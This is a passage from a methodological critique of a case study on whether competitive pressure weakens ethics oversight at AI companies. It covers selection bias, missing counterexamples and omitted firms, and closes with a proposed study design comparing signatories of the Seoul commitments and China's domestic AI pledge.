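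Geddes tested the idea on a much larger group of developing countries. She scored labour repression in each from 1, where workers could organise and strike freely, to 4, where the government banned or completely controlled unions or where workers faced very severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the differences in growth, and the countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly on average. The original researchers were right that the fast-growing countries repressed labour, but repression was just as common in the slow-growing ones.

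Geddes also showed that a researcher can select on the outcome by accident. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. But incomes in East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing only East Asian countries meant choosing fast-growing ones. In Frimpong's study, public controversy may similarly be an indirect sign of weak oversight.

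Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory about labour, because a more complex analysis might still have found an effect. Frimpong's theory could also be correct, even though these four cases cannot establish it.

### Twenty invented companies

Suppose 10 AI companies face strong competitive pressure and 10 face little. Five in each group weaken their ethical oversight, so pressure makes no difference.

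A researcher now looks for companies that face strong pressure and have weakened their oversight, finds five, and studies four of them. Because all four face strong pressure, pressure seems to explain why they weakened their oversight.

The researcher would get the same result if pressure had a large effect, or even if it made companies more careful:

| Effect of pressure | High-pressure companies that weaken oversight | Low-pressure companies that weaken oversight | Result of the four-case study |
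|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Weakens oversight | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Protects oversight | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 4 |

A study that gives the same answer in all three situations cannot help anyone tell them apart.

Choosing four high-pressure companies at random would be more informative. If half of the ten had weakened their oversight, the chance that all four chosen companies had done so would be 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7, or 1 in 42. Finding weakened oversight in all four would therefore be good evidence that most high-pressure companies weaken their oversight. To show that pressure was the reason, the researcher would still have to look at the low-pressure companies.

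Selecting on the outcome can answer one question, which is whether a condition is necessary for that outcome. If a theory says that oversight weakens only under pressure, a researcher can look for companies that weakened it and check whether any faced little pressure. One clear example would refute the theory. But the selection criteria have to let pressure vary, and Frimpong's do not.

Four well-documented cases can still suggest how pressure might weaken oversight. A researcher could trace how a rival's launch led to an earlier deadline, a shorter review and an objection that came too late. Frimpong's five mechanisms are useful because other researchers can look for them elsewhere.

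### Microsoft and the missing counterexample

Microsoft had less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI, and Frimpong notes that it had formal review processes before the recent rush to release AI products. Frimpong uses the case to argue that even mature oversight systems can lose influence, although it might look like one in which oversight survived competition.

The two sources in the Microsoft discussion do not support that conclusion. One is Microsoft's own account of its principles. The other is the paper on language models that Gebru co-wrote at Google, which predates ChatGPT and is not about Microsoft's decisions. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India would have been much better evidence, but Frimpong does not mention it.

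It is hard to say what Microsoft could have done to count against the theory. Frimpong accepts that some companies may maintain strong oversight under pressure and includes a category for them, but does not explain what evidence would put a company in it. If open conflict is a sign of suppression, and a lack of visible conflict shows that well-governed companies are at risk too, every company will seem to fit the theory.

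A clear counterexample would be a launch that Microsoft's responsible AI staff delayed while a rival was about to release a similar product. Another would be evidence that Microsoft accepted as many of the staff's objections after ChatGPT's release as before it. In August 2026, a month after the journal accepted the paper, OpenAI paused some of its training, which is a possible counterexample.

Frimpong's method could also filter out counterexamples. To avoid relying on isolated events, Frimpong reports a pattern only when several sources consistently support it. This is a sensible precaution against rumours, but it could exclude a launch that ethics staff stopped, which may well be an isolated event with a single source.

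Researchers can use a case that does not fit their theory to refine it. *Building Theories from Case Study Research* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a guide that Frimpong cites, describes a study of politics among senior managers. The researchers had concluded that managers formed stable alliances, but one company did not match. Its management team was new, so the researchers revised the theory to say that alliances become more stable over time. The Microsoft case might have led to a similar refinement, for example that formal reviews settle some disputes before they become public.

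### The case for choosing companies this way

Frimpong explicitly aims for analytical generalisation, which means using cases to build or test a theory without claiming how common the result is. Frimpong's selection makes more sense for developing a theory than for statistical generalisation, which means inferring how common something is in a population from a sample of it.

The methodologist Robert Yin makes the standard argument for this approach. In a passage quoted by the evaluation methods website BetterEvaluation, he writes that case studies, like experiments, are "generalizable to theoretical propositions and not to populations ...". A chemist does not need a random sample of test tubes to learn from an experiment, but the theory has to hold when other researchers test it under different conditions.

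Eisenhardt similarly argues that random selection is unnecessary for building a theory and often undesirable. She says researchers with only a few cases should choose ones in which they can clearly observe the process they are studying. In *What is the Eisenhardt Method, really?* (2021), she defends choosing cases where the phenomenon is likely to occur. For example, one study of how start-ups raise money included only start-ups that had succeeded at least once. By that standard, Frimpong had good reason to begin with companies known for disputes.

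But Eisenhardt also recommends designs that separate competing explanations. Researchers can choose "polar types", cases that are similar in many ways but have opposite results. One study compared successful and unsuccessful collaborations within each of six software firms, so differences between the firms could not explain the results. Frimpong has no such contrast between or within companies.

Selection bias can still distort a study's explanation when the study makes no claims about the whole industry, because any feature that all the chosen companies share can look like a cause. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a paper on selection bias in qualitative research, says researchers should worry about this bias even if they do not care how general their findings are.

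BetterEvaluation advises researchers to examine rival explanations. One rival to Frimpong's theory is that ethics staff never had much power to lose. Another is that large American companies attract more journalists, so more of their disputes are documented.

Frimpong also goes beyond analytical generalisation at one point, suggesting that ethics suppression "may be a widespread issue in competitive AI environments". Part of this claim is that the problem is not limited to badly governed companies, which one convincing case at a well-governed company would support. But four companies chosen partly for their controversies provide almost no evidence about how widespread the problem is.

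The Future of Life Institute offers somewhat better evidence on how common retreats are, because it did not choose companies for their controversies. It selected nine, mainly by their models' positions on the Arena leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment in advanced AI, and required at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Five of the nine had published safety frameworks, and four of those five had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

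Retreating from commitments seems common among the leading companies with frameworks, but weakening a pause pledge is different from ignoring ethics staff. Because all nine companies compete in the same fast-moving industry, the institute's findings cannot show whether companies under less pressure would have kept their pledges.

### What the omitted companies add

Anthropic appears to meet all four of Frimpong's criteria, but Frimpong does not explain why it was left out. Including it would have made the pattern less consistent. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, citing competition, but refused the Pentagon's terms even though a rival had accepted them. A theory based on competitive pressure needs to explain why the company dropped one commitment and kept another.

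Google, Meta and Microsoft have no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a difference between Anthropic and these companies could come from who controls them, how much competitive pressure they face, or both.

Amazon signed the Seoul commitments as well as the White House ones, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, and was among the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. If Frimpong left Amazon out because its AI ethics staff had attracted less controversy, the case study may have lost a useful comparison. A lack of controversy could mean that oversight works or that staff do not talk to journalists.

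xAI raises a different problem, because it may have had little oversight to suppress. It has published a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Competition might explain why xAI did not build stronger oversight, but Frimpong's theory is about oversight that exists and loses influence. Evidence on xAI is also becoming harder to find, since the company did not answer the institute's 2026 survey after answering the previous one.

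The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Mistral, the French developer, consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. If so, the company's main problem may be that its leaders doubt that the risks are serious, rather than that its safety staff have lost an argument.

Open release makes Mistral harder to compare with companies that keep control of their models. Mistral told Axios that open models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Its customers also make safety decisions, which a study of Mistral's internal reviews would miss. The same problem affects Meta, which is in Frimpong's study. A company cannot take back copies of a model's weights after releasing them, so a review after release can achieve much less than it could at OpenAI.

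### Promises made by Chinese developers

Chinese companies are the largest gap. Only one of them, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a similar domestic pledge, as Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

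Both sets of commitments cover red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and internal structures for managing risk. The Seoul text focuses on setting red lines and deciding what to do if a model crosses them. The Chinese pledge has more detailed requirements for protecting data and infrastructure, and a specific provision on open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government was trying to show support for AI. A researcher who judged every company by its red lines would therefore hold many Chinese developers to a commitment they had not made.

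These promises are also less clearly voluntary. The think tank that announced the pledge belongs to a Chinese government ministry, which also guides the industry alliance behind the pledge. According to Singer, the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might keep its promise because it expects the promise to become law, even if its own ethics staff have little power.

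The Future of Life Institute tried to account for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. It still found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. With so few documents, a case study based on public sources would have the same disclosure problem as the scorecards.

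### How to design a better study

A stronger study would start with a defined population, such as every company that signed the Seoul commitments or the Chinese pledge. That would include more than 30 companies, and the researchers could not exclude any of them for having an uneventful record. The findings would not cover companies that signed neither, such as those too cautious or too indifferent to make a promise.

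The researchers would first list each company's promises and the later decisions that tested them, with dates. The list would show how often companies kept, weakened or ignored their commitments, at least where public evidence exists. The dates would help rule out some causes, because a rival's launch cannot explain an earlier decision.

Researchers would need to measure competitive pressure without looking at how each company behaved. They could use Arena's historical rankings to compare a company's best model with its nearest rival's in the month of each decision. This measure would leave out pressure from investors and military customers, so they would also have to record financing deals and major contracts.

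Every frontier AI company faces some competition, so the comparison would mostly be between stronger and weaker pressure. Researchers could compare one company's decisions when it had a clear lead with its decisions when a rival was close. This would hold its country, and usually its ownership, constant. Laws, staff numbers and other factors change over time, so the researchers should also check companies whose competitive position stayed the same.

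They could then choose eight companies for closer study:

| | Kept an important commitment | Weakened an important commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals were close** | 2 companies | 2 companies |
| **Rivals were further behind or ahead** | 2 companies | 2 companies |

This design is similar to a British study that Eisenhardt describes, which compared one successful and one unsuccessful firm in each of four markets. The eight companies could not show how common each result is, because the researchers would have fixed the number of companies with each result in advance. The list of all the signatories' promises would show how common each result is, and the eight cases would help explain the results.

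At least two people should code the evidence separately, and one of them should not know how much pressure the company was under. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their yes-or-no questions, and judging whether staff had "operational authority" is much harder. The team should include someone who reads Chinese and should publish its codes and disagreements.

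Interviews with current and former ethics staff, product managers and executives could fill some of the gaps in public documents. The researchers should ask about launches that the company delayed or cancelled, since these successes are the most likely to be missing from public sources.

Before collecting this evidence, the researchers should write down which results would count against their theory that companies are less likely to act on staff objections when rivals are close. Suppose staff raised 40 serious objections when rivals were close and 40 when they were not. If 20 in each group led to a change, pressure would appear to have had no effect on whether companies acted on objections. If 10 led to a change when rivals were close and 30 when they were not, the result would support the theory. The researchers would also need to check whether staff raised fewer objections under pressure,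 because people who expect to be ignored may stop objecting.
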